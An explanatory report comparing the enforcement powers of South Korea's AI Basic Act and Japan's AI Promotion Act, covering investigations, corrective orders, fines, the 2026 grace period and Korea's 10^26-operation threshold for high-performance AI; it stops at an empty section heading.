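# Enforcement powers under Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

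## The two laws and what leverage over an AI developer means

South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act are their countries' framework laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Each commits the government to support AI research and industry, sets up bodies to plan AI policy, and gives officials some powers over companies that develop or sell AI. Korea's science ministry can investigate a company, order it to correct a violation and fine it. Japan's government can only inquire, advise and publish what it finds, and a company that ignores the advice faces no penalty. In November 2026, a Japanese government working group outlined an amendment that would allow the government to issue orders and impose penalties.

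### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* (another English name for the same law). It merges 19 bills, by the count in the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, notes a grace period of at least one year in which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines.

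Article 1 names human rights and dignity, quality of life, and national competitiveness among the law's purposes, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the text concerns competitiveness. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles in the version of January 2026. Seventeen make up the chapter on technology and industry, which covers subjects such as training data, data centres, start-ups and AI clusters. Six, Articles 31 to 36, put duties on companies. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the law is promotional. In the week the law took effect, the ministry told reporters that the law's main purpose was to foster growth in the domestic AI sector, according to The Korea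 Herald.

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the enforcement powers in Korea's AI Basic Act largely as a concession made to get the law passed. An earlier bill declared that the state should allow AI products first and regulate them later. Civic groups attacked the clause, the National Human Rights Commission recommended its removal in 2023, and the bill lapsed with the legislative term in 2024. The next Assembly dropped the clause. According to Park, ministry officials have since hinted that they wanted a legal basis for industrial support and accepted regulation because activist groups and progressive lawmakers would not have backed the law without it. Park also thinks the ministry, which has roots in telecoms regulation, was expanding its authority. This is an insider's reading, from a law professor who advised the ministry against copying the European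 Union's approach, but it fits the law's balance between industrial support and regulation.

An amendment to Korea's AI Basic Act that took effect on 21 July 2026 was again mostly promotional. It requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Other proposals would increase state control. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, one of which would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. In November, Korea's presidential AI council decided to revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Any new powers over AI companies will therefore probably come as changes to the AI Basic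 Act.

### High-impact AI

Much of the Korean law depends on the category of high-impact AI, which covers AI that both could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. The list includes energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, medical devices and transport. It also includes hiring, loan assessment, school grading, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and decisions by public bodies that affect the public. The government can add fields by decree.

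Under Korea's AI Basic Act, a company that offers AI must check in advance whether its product is "high-impact" AI, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If it is, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results as far as technology allows, a plan to protect users, human oversight, and documents showing it has done all this.

The ministry's January 2026 guideline narrowed this broad legal category in practice, mostly to systems that make decisions with no human involved. Hiring software, for instance, counts only where the hiring is fully automated. The Korea Herald reported that month that the government knew of no domestic service in the category, though self-driving cars at level 4 or above could qualify later.

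The guideline also affects who gets protection. Park considers a hiring tool that one firm builds, a second resells and a third uses to screen applicants. The builder and the reseller have the duties, and the employer is the "user" they must protect. The rejected applicant's only protection is an impact assessment, which companies should "endeavor" to carry out under the law.

Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on its use, so a general chatbot does not fall into the category just by being very capable. Korea addresses capability through a separate safety duty for the largest models.

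### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* page shows that the law came into force in two steps, on 4 June and 1 September 2025. The chapters on a national AI plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters took effect in September. The Prime Minister chairs the headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy under the Prime Minister, handles the headquarters' affairs and administers the law.

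Japan's AI Promotion Act is more plainly promotional than Korea's AI Basic Act. The Cabinet Office's bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, came with a short statement of reasons that cites better lives for citizens and sound economic development but does not mention harm. The government wanted Japan to become the world's "most AI-friendly country", but Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 ranked it only twelfth in private AI investment.

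Article 3 of the law states that misuse of AI can facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency and other measures to address these harms. A closing provision also requires the government to review how the law is working and act on the findings where necessary, so the legislature left room for stronger powers from the start.

### The legal tools

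Suppose a company sells a chatbot that, in the company's own tests, often helps users break into computer networks. The company has kept the results private, and a government wants to see them.

A duty is a rule that binds a company without anyone having to ask. For example, a law might require every chatbot company to run tests and file the results once a year. Article 7 of Japan's law also imposes a duty, but no article penalises a breach. In the government's English translation, businesses "must cooperate" with official measures, whereas citizens and research institutes need only endeavour to do so (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum treats the business duty as a reasonable-efforts clause too, which is weaker than the translation's wording, though the difference has little practical effect without a penalty.

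With an information request, officials write to the company and ask for the test results. If the company does not have to answer, it can send a flattering summary or nothing. An inspection gives the company less choice, because officials go to its premises and read the raw results in its files. They may also find things they did not know to ask for, such as an earlier test with worse results.

After reading the results, the government may want the chatbot fixed. An order is a binding instruction to fix it, or to stop offering it until it is fixed. In Korea, this is called a corrective order.

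Money penalties come in two legal forms. The authority can impose an administrative fine without a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty goes through a prosecutor and a court and can include prison. Depending on the law, it can fall on an individual, such as a manager who deleted the results, as well as on the company. With either form, a legislature can punish the sale of an unsafe chatbot, or only the failure to hand over the results or obey the order. A penalty for that failure alone is an indirect penalty. A company that faces only indirect penalties can sell a bad product and be penalized only if officials notice, write to it, and it refuses to comply.

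Administrative guidance is a request or advice that the company may lawfully decline. Officials might suggest that it share the results with a public testing body and delay a new feature. Many companies would agree, either to keep good relations with the ministry or because the advice is sensible. Public naming gives the others a reason to reconsider. The government publishes the company's name with an account of the harm or the refusal, which can lead customers, investors and journalists to put pressure on the company.

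Korea's law relies on inspections, orders and fines under Articles 40 and 43. Japan's relies on inquiry and guidance under Article 16, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* interprets the government's powers as including public naming.

### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and work through long tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, and all three are American.

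Korea has strong technology companies. Naver held about 63 percent of the domestic search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30 percent. But Park found that no Korean model had reached the amount of training computation at which Korea's safety duty can begin to apply, and that only a few American ones probably had. Training at that scale is expensive, and Japan's private investment in AI has been a fraction of the American, Chinese or British total.

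The gap worries Korean officials. Ha Jung-woo, standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, said in August 2026 that the government should review whether its national foundation model project can still narrow it (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The United States had imposed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and Ha warned that controls on the best models could return at any time.

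That warning matters for enforcement because a government that fears losing access to a model has a reason to be lenient with the company that makes it. Park writes that the South Korean government carefully weighed American companies' views on the AI Basic Act, with the military alliance, possible trade friction and access to the companies' technology in mind.

A developer's location also limits the legal tools. If the test results in the chatbot example are on a server in California, a Korean or Japanese inspector cannot simply walk in and read them. Either state can reach only the local part of the business, such as a subsidiary, a sales contract or access to customers. Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in the country that deals with the ministry. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive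 law on safe AI usage* (2026) named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the criteria for this requirement when the law took effect.

### Four questions about leverage

Leverage over a company is the ability to make it do something it would not have done anyway. Four questions give a better measure of leverage than counting the powers in a statute, since a long list may contain nothing that a large company fears.

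Leverage over an AI developer depends partly on whether the state can get information the company would prefer to keep private. Frontier developers already publish a good deal about their models, so a power that yields only published material adds little. Officials need to know about tests that went badly and incidents that nobody outside the company has heard about. They also need a way to tell whether they have received all of this information.

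A regulator also has leverage if it can order a change. Advice may be enough when a fix is cheap or the company already partly agrees, but an order matters when the fix would delay a release, remove a popular feature or cost a lot of money. Ordering a change also depends on the first power, because officials who have not seen the test results will struggle to specify what the company should fix.

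When a company refuses to comply, the fine is the easiest loss to measure, but it may not be the largest. The company can also lose customers, goodwill with a ministry, or public contracts. Korea's law already uses contracts as leverage. Article 35 directs state agencies to give priority to high-impact AI products that have been through an impact assessment, so a company that skips the assessment may lose a sale without breaking a rule. A company deciding whether to comply will weigh all these losses against what compliance would require, which for a frontier developer might mean holding back a major product.

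Korea's law applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it can cover an American developer, but that does not mean the ministry can make the developer obey. A developer can change a model most easily before release, and it may use the model internally for months before any customer sees it. Korea's duties on high-impact AI apply only when a company provides the AI or a product that uses it, so they do not cover a model that its developer is still using only internally.

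## Korea's power to investigate, order and fine

Article 40 of the AI Basic Act allows the science ministry to investigate a company and give it orders. Under Article 43, the ministry can impose administrative fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,300 when the law took effect.

### What can start an investigation

Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported that the ministry added Article 40 on 21 November 2024, the day a National Assembly subcommittee approved the bill, and that lawmakers passed the article without much discussion. The subcommittee met for about five hours and also approved bills on phone sales and digital inclusion. The ministry told lawmakers that it wanted the power to investigate problems such as deepfake crimes.

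The ministry's power to investigate extends well beyond deepfakes. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry can open an investigation when it learns of an actual or potential violation, or when it receives a report or civil complaint about one, so it does not need proof to start. A complaint from a competitor would presumably count.

The suspected violation has to concern one of these duties:

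- labelling the output of generative AI, which is AI that produces content such as text, images and sound
- labelling deepfakes, or telling viewers about them
- making high-performance AI safe, and reporting to the ministry on the measures taken
- making high-impact AI safe and reliable

This list does not include the duties to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, to appoint a domestic representative, or to check whether a product is high-impact. The last omission matters less than it seems, because a company that wrongly decides its hiring software is not high-impact will probably also skip the safety measures, and the ministry can investigate that.

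The list matters more for a general chatbot. In the earlier example, a company's private tests show that its chatbot often helps users break into computer networks. If the chatbot is neither high-performance nor high-impact AI, only the labelling duties on the list apply to it. Officials could ask how the company marks the chatbot's output, but Article 40 would give them no clear ground to demand the hacking tests.

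Once officials have grounds to investigate, they can demand data from the company and inspect its premises. Asia Economy reported that they may enter its offices and examine ledgers and documents. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticises the lack of clear limits on these data demands. The American think tank, which wants the law's regulatory chapter cut back, recommended restricting them to what officials need to check compliance, such as records of risk management and user protection, and excluding unrelated business data.

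Companies with high-impact AI must keep such records for five years, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) by Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm that took part in discussions on the law. They must also publish the main points of their plans for managing risks and explaining results, but may leave out trade secrets. The ministry can use an inspection to read what the public version omits.

The government may have less to inspect than under the statute alone, because its enforcement decree, which fills in the law's details, lets some companies rely on measures already taken for other reasons or by others. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from November 2025, set out two such rules for high-impact AI. A company meets its duties if it has taken the same or similar measures under another law, such as the Digital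 Medical Products Act. A company that builds a service on someone else's AI meets its duties if the developer has already met them.

### Orders and fines

If the ministry finds a violation of a duty on the list, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Cooley, an American law firm, describes this more broadly, as a power to suspend a service that threatens safety. DLA Piper's account is more precise, because it cites the paragraph on orders, Article 40(3), and ties each order to a violation. On that account, a company that has met every duty on the list could keep selling a product that officials consider dangerous, unless some other law stopped it.

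Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won if a company fails to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, fails to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeys an order. The table combines these violations with the duties that the ministry can investigate.

| Duty | Can the ministry investigate under Article 40? | What can follow a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | No | A fine |
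| Label AI-generated output and deepfakes | Yes | An order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Make high-performance AI safe and report on it | Yes | An order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Make high-impact AI safe and reliable | Yes | An order, then a fine if the company disobeys |
| Appoint a domestic representative | No | A fine |

If an app puts celebrities' faces into videos without a label and a viewer complains, the ministry can demand the company's records, inspect its office and order it to add labels. The company risks a fine only if it ignores the order, not for the unlabelled videos it has already produced. However, the ministry can fine a company without first issuing an order if the company runs its customer service on a chatbot without telling customers.

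For labelling and both safety duties, the fine is an indirect penalty because a company is fined only if it ignores an order. The fines in the other two rows of the table do not require an ignored order, although The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that all fines do.

The ministry can fine a company for failing to notify users but cannot use Article 40 to investigate the failure. This gap should rarely matter in practice, because officials can open the product and check for a notice, and they can spot most missing labels the same way. Safety is harder to judge from outside, because a company may post a good risk management plan on its website and ignore it, and only internal records would show this.

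ITIF also complains that the penalties do not distinguish minor slips from systemic harm. It asked for the decree to set higher penalties for repeated or systemic violations and low ones for first offences. Under Article 43, however, the decree could only vary fines below the cap.

### Refusing an inspection

Sources disagree on whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley lists "refusing government inspections" as finable, along with violating orders, but DLA Piper, ITIF and Shin & Kim omit inspection refusals. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), written four days after the vote, already listed the same three violations.

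The shorter list is almost certainly correct. DLA Piper matches each violation to a numbered item in Article 43(1). Item 1 covers notice to users, item 2 covers the domestic representative, and item 3 covers orders. None of these covers a refusal. Cooley cites no article for its longer list, and it may have treated inspections and the orders that follow them as one step.

So a company that refuses an inspection owes no fine under the AI Basic Act for the refusal itself. The ministry probably cannot order the company to open its files and then fine it for disobeying, either. In DLA Piper's account, orders address violations of the duties listed in Article 40, and cooperating with inspectors is not one of them. Officials would have to establish a violation with other evidence and order the company to correct it, and they could fine the company only if it disobeyed that order.

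This is a serious weakness because the ministry has the least power to compel a company where it most needs the company's information. Officials can often prove a labelling violation without the company's help, but the results of a failed safety test may exist only on the company's servers. A developer with embarrassing results could calculate that refusing would cost less than complying, particularly if the results would lead to an order to change a major product.

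Most Korean companies would probably let the inspectors in anyway. The science ministry, which inspects them, also runs the support programmes that take up most of the law, so a start-up that wants help with data or computing costs has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Other regulators keep their own powers, and DLA Piper expects the privacy, communications and competition authorities to go on handling AI cases in their fields, so a company that refused the science ministry could still face them. A foreign developer that takes no Korean support has less to lose from a poor relationship with the science ministry.

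The law's one criminal provision, Article 42, covers people who leak a business's confidential information they learned while performing duties under the law, so it does not help the ministry here. According to ITIF, they face up to three years in prison or a criminal fine of up to 30 million won. Article 41 treats committee members from outside government, and people to whom the ministry entrusts work, as public officials for the purpose of penalties.

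Article 42 therefore protects companies that hand over secrets and partly addresses ITIF's worry about confidentiality. But a criminal penalty applies only after a leak and does not limit what officials can ask for. The Korea Herald says the law imposes no criminal penalties, which is accurate for companies that break its rules but not for people who leak secrets.

### The dispute over the power to investigate

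Start-ups told the ministry at a meeting that an investigation can hurt a company even if it ends without an order, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* (April 2025). One representative said that a malicious complaint would force a start-up to divert staff and time to the investigation. Start-ups lack the legal teams that large corporations have, the representative added, so the process alone "could destroy a startup in an instant".

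Start-ups also feared being investigated for things they could not control. One speaker gave the example of a start-up that makes AI video-editing software for a film company and is blamed when the film company removes the watermark the start-up added. The fear has some basis. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that the law penalises providers of AI services, not the broadcasters or publishers that use them. One of the amendment bills that 안 counted in the summer of 2026 would have AI developers add a machine-readable mark and the companies running the services add one that users can see.

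In November 2024, an unnamed aide to a legislative committee member told Asia Economy that the state had "gained the authority to arbitrarily investigate companies whenever it wants". In April 2025, Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed delaying the law's regulations by three years. That October, she pressed the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, to relax the rules on investigations and fines. Bae conceded that start-ups felt significant pressure from the investigation power and said the ministry was considering a grace period, according to Asia Economy.

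The ministry's other concession was to write exceptions into the enforcement decree. Its November 2025 draft allowed officials to skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence, or if someone had made the report or complaint for an improper purpose. ITIF's summary of an earlier draft describes the second exception as covering complaints that are frivolous or meant to obstruct officials.

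Neither exception gives a company much protection. One lets officials skip an investigation when they already have enough evidence, which saves time but hardly helps a company that has broken the rules. The other, for improper complaints, addresses the start-ups' main fear, but the ministry decides what counts as improper. The ministry could already decline to investigate before the decree, because Article 40 permits investigations but does not require them. Companies at the April 2025 meeting had asked for specific criteria, warning that officials could otherwise interpret the exceptions as they liked, but the wording in the November draft did little to solve that problem.

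One argument for keeping the power is that it protects people whom AI might harm. Kim Hyung-jun, who heads the AI law centre at the National Information Society Agency, a public body, defended the law at a round table in January 2026 reported by ZDNet Korea, a technology news site. He said its purpose was to prevent risks to people's lives, bodies and basic rights, not to reduce risks for companies, and that strict safeguards were essential in high-impact fields. He also thought companies had exaggerated their legal risk, since the law contains no criminal punishment for them.

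Some civic groups thought the law was too weak even with Article 40. In November 2024, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy questioned whether lawmakers had discussed the law properly. Civic groups also objected that it had no sanctions for "prohibited AI", meaning products that harm human dignity, peace or safety.

The start-ups have a point about cost, but it does not justify removing the ministry's power to investigate. Without it, the ministry would have to rely on what companies say about the safety of high-impact AI. The ministry could instead set deadlines, ask small companies for fewer documents, or require complainants to show some evidence before an inspection. Repealing Article 40 would also benefit frontier developers, which can afford lawyers and have far more information that a regulator might want.

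### The grace period

The grace period delays enforcement but leaves the law's duties in force. Before the law took effect, the nominee for science minister supported amending it to suspend the fines, according to MLex. The fines stayed in the law, and in November 2025 the ministry announced a grace period for fines only. By 6 January 2026, ministry official Choi Woo-seok was promising to defer investigations as well and to concentrate on advice and publicity.

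Accounts differ on whether investigations have stopped completely. The Korea Herald reported from a ministry briefing on 20 January that the ministry would carry out no investigations during the grace period. ZDNet Korea, reporting on the same briefing, wrote that investigations and fines would "in principle" not apply, which leaves room for exceptions. The ministry's announcement the next day named some exceptions. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the ministry would investigate only in exceptional cases of deaths, human rights violations or national damage.

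Shin & Kim, citing two ministry press releases, likewise describe investigations in "very exceptional circumstances", and the International Trade Administration gives the same exception. The ministry has therefore kept the power to investigate but strictly limited when it will use it.

The examples all involve serious harm. A fatal accident with a self-driving car would probably qualify, but alarming test results from a chatbot or missing labels on a few thousand images probably would not. The ministry is therefore unlikely to use Article 40 during the grace period to discover a danger before it hurts anyone.

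It is less clear whether the exception covers fines. The International Trade Administration says the ministry may both investigate and fine in exceptional cases, while Shin & Kim describes the exception as applying only to investigations. If the ministry investigated a death and the company refused an order to fix its product, the ministry might have to either break its promise to defer fines or let the order lose credibility.

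The grace period is a ministry policy, not a term of the law. Cho describes it as part of the legislation, but Shin & Kim and the ministry's press release present it as the ministry's decision. The ministry could presumably extend it, end it after the promised year or add exceptions without asking the National Assembly. This makes the grace period less secure for companies than the statutory suspension the nominee had supported.

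### Enforcement in 2026

Accounts of how the ministry has applied the law in 2026 describe advice, guidelines and plans for reform, but no investigations, corrective orders or fines. The ministry may have made inquiries without publicizing them, but its own test for investigating is death or serious rights violations, and an investigation into something that serious would probably have attracted attention.

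The help desk, which the Korea AI and software industry association runs for the ministry, has done most of the visible work. It opened on the day the law took effect and received 552 inquiries in about ten weeks, 262 by phone and 290 online, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 지원데스크, 주간 상담 3분의 1로 '뚝'* (2026). Companies made about 69 percent of the online inquiries, split fairly evenly between large and smaller firms. About half the questions concerned labelling and other transparency rules, and a fifth asked whether a product counted as high-impact AI.

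Weekly inquiries fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. ZDNet Korea took this as a sign that companies were coming to understand the law. That may be partly right, but companies also have less reason to ask about a rule when they know the ministry will not fine them for breaking it. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online inquiries in total by late September. That works out to roughly seven a week since the end of March, down from almost thirty a week before.

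Of the 461 inquiries, 212 were about transparency, and 조 reported that companies were still unsure how to label AI content and how to tell whether a product was high-impact. The ministry had issued a casebook in March that explained the reasoning behind its answers and included a checklist for companies without compliance staff. It also issued guidelines on labelling, high-impact AI, impact assessments and the safety of advanced models.

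Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that only a little over ten companies had asked the ministry by mid-September for a formal ruling on whether their AI is high-impact. In January, the ministry had estimated that the law covered roughly 1,800 of Korea's 2,500 AI companies, according to SBS. Most of them have no high-impact product under the ministry's narrow guideline, so the low number is not surprising. Companies may also dislike what a request involves. At the January round table, Jung Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance, a start-up support group, complained that the ministry asked for an outline of training data and other information that could include trade secrets.

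The ministry is revising two guidelines on high-impact AI, one on how to identify it and one on what companies must do about it. An official told Seoul Shinmun that the internal target was January 2027, with publication by the end of June at the latest. The ministry is collecting cases of harm from AI to make the criteria more specific. Clearer criteria could give investigators a firmer basis for their findings, since a company can easily dispute a violation when it is unclear whether its product counts as high-impact.

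None of the main changes to the law itself, proposed or passed, would strengthen inspections. In March 2026, the ministry set up a research group on reform and gave it five examples of possible amendments, according to ZDNet Korea. They included limiting the deepfake rules to content about people, narrowing the definition of high-impact AI while adding a government register, and making public bodies publish their impact assessments. The list did not include a fine for refusing an inspection. The group was to produce drafts by June and take its proposals to the presidential AI council in the last quarter of the year. An amendment that passed in October 2026 requires training data built through government projects to go into a shared hub, according to Newspim.

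The minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027. The Korea Herald reported that officials said at the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. Seoul Shinmun's September account of the ministry's plans for January mentions no extension. But the ministry has a reason to consider one. If the new criteria for high-impact AI appear only in the spring, inspectors who start work in January will have to apply guidelines that the ministry has already decided to replace.

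## Korea's safety duty for the largest models

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires companies with high-performance AI to manage its risks and report to the science ministry. The category covers only the largest and most advanced models, regardless of how customers use them. According to The Korea Herald, officials called the duty a world first when the law took effect, but said no existing model qualified.

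### What a developer must do

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the duty in its comments on a draft ministry notice. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

If a chatbot that often helps users break into computer networks counted as high-performance AI, its developer would have to treat hacking as a risk, assess its severity, reduce it and report the results. Officials who suspected that the report left out the tests with the worst results could open an investigation and demand them. They have no clear ground to do this for an ordinary chatbot. If they found a violation, they could order the company to correct it, and fine the company if it disobeyed.

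Officials might struggle to prove a violation, because Article 32 sets no level of risk that a model must stay below. A developer that found a hacking problem, added a weak filter and reported both could say it had complied. Officials would then have to show that the filter did too little. Lee criticizes the whole law on similar grounds, arguing that its assessments and reports focus on process, with little regard for whether the resulting systems are safe.

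It is also unclear when the duty begins. A duty that covers the model's whole life should include training, before release. But DLA Piper describes an AI developer under the law as a company that develops and provides AI, so a company that uses a new model only internally may not have the duty until it offers the model to someone else.

### Reporting incidents

The law leaves the details of Article 32 to a ministry notice. Under the draft that BSA commented on in August 2026, a company must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must describe its first response within seven days of that report. Within 15 days, it must explain the cause, the damage, what it did to remove any remaining danger and how it will prevent a repeat.

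The ministry could learn from these reports about incidents unknown outside the company. The reports would not cover a bad test result, because the draft defines an incident as a risk that has materialised or serious harm to public safety. The ministry would learn about the hacking tests only through the developer's general report on its safety measures.

BSA considers the definition of an incident too broad because it covers violations of basic rights, and Korea's constitution protects many of these, including privacy, equality and property. BSA warns that companies could report minor errors, or could assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. Assessing fewer risks would be worse for the ministry, which depends on developers to find them. BSA proposes limiting reports to harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, but this could exclude a large leak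 of private conversations.

BSA also wants the 24 hours to start only once a company has confirmed an incident. That would spare companies from reporting false alarms, but a company could then delay its report by investigating slowly. A short preliminary report, which the company could later withdraw, would mostly solve this problem.

BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until a study group on reforming the law had finished. At that point, the details of the duty were still set out in guidelines that do not bind companies.

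### The three tests for high-performance AI

A model counts as high-performance AI if it meets these criteria:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights

According to BSA, a model must meet all three criteria, and DLA Piper also joins them with an "and". Cooley (2026) mentions only the amount of computation, but this appears to be a shortened description. SBS reported from a ministry briefing that officials would consider a model's design goals and risk together with its computation. Officials therefore have some discretion over which models above the computation threshold to include, but they cannot add a model below it.

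Korea's threshold of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is the total number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations or FLOPs, used to train a model from start to finish. Training adjusts the model's internal settings over and over until its answers improve, and each adjustment takes a huge number of these operations. Lee mistakenly describes the threshold as a number of operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

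OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gives a sense of the scale. Leaked data suggested that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice, so this estimate assumes a third of it. It also assumes 95 days of training, or about 8.2 million seconds:

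25,000 chips × 312 trillion operations per second × 1/3 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about a fifth of Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even at top speed for all 95 days, the chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25. At a third of top speed, they would need almost 15 months to reach the threshold. Newer H100 chips, which a data analyst quoted by Transformer considers about three times as good, would need about five months. The estimate fits the ministry's description, reported by ZDNet Korea (2026), of tens of thousands of chips running for several months.

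Counting training computation is harder near the threshold. The ministry's draft notice includes all computation related to training, such as data preparation and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model). Companies may leave out computation that did not substantially improve the model's performance, but BSA points out that the draft does not define "substantially". For instance, a company might exclude a long training run it abandoned, while an inspector might think the company learned enough from the run that it should count.

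The draft also gives the full duty to any company that modifies a smaller model enough to bring it into the category. BSA objects that this company may know little about the original training, while the original developer has no duty. Such cases should be rare. If the original developer used 9 × 10^25 operations, the second company would have to add 10^25, nearly half the estimated total for training GPT-4, and few companies that adapt other firms' models are likely to use that much.

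### Whether any model qualifies

In January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, The Korea Herald reported. SBS reported that practically none did. Park thought that a few American models had probably passed the computation threshold. The government and Park could both be right if those models failed one of the other tests, but it would be odd to decide that the largest American models were not state of the art or posed no serious risk. The ministry may have lacked good figures, since outsiders usually have to estimate how much computation a developer used.

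The ministry does not appear to have named a qualifying model since then. In September, the Korean news agency Newsis (2026) listed the three criteria in an article on American calls to slow AI development, but named no model that met them.

Some newer models may well have passed the 10^26 threshold. Transformer reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But OpenAI has since released figures on how well its models do at this stage, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), sees steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards and a huge leap by GPT-6.2. These gains can come from better methods as well as more computation, so the figures do not show which models crossed the threshold.

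### Anthropic's figures and the threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the statement, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Kaplan also wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

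A few Claude models may exceed the threshold, so the Korean government's January statement may be out of date. The larger problem is the models below the threshold. Unless the ministry would count computing operations that Anthropic left out, Article 32's safety duty, which Korea wrote for the most advanced AI, does not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, however capable or dangerous they are. Anthropic is one of the three leading developers, and it has advanced the frontier with models that the duty does not cover.

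Developers can do this because they have found other ways to improve a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing code and is rewarded when it succeeds. Kaplan compared several models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

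OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limiting AI development by pretraining loss alone. Kaplan used the example to argue against this, because such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

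Korea's threshold is somewhat better, because reinforcement learning is a form of training and would presumably count towards the total. But it counts every operation equally, even though some add far more capability than others. It also leaves out the computation a model uses to work on tasks after training. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could solve harder tasks when allowed more of this computation.

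A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the Korean law came into force in January 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 by January 2028, which is less than 3 percent of the threshold.

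Some earlier researchers expected thresholds to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising their thresholds. Raising Korea's threshold now would worsen its main problem. Caputo (2025) came closer to Korea's situation in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that laws on frontier AI assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining while companies were starting to turn to other methods.

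### The case for keeping a threshold

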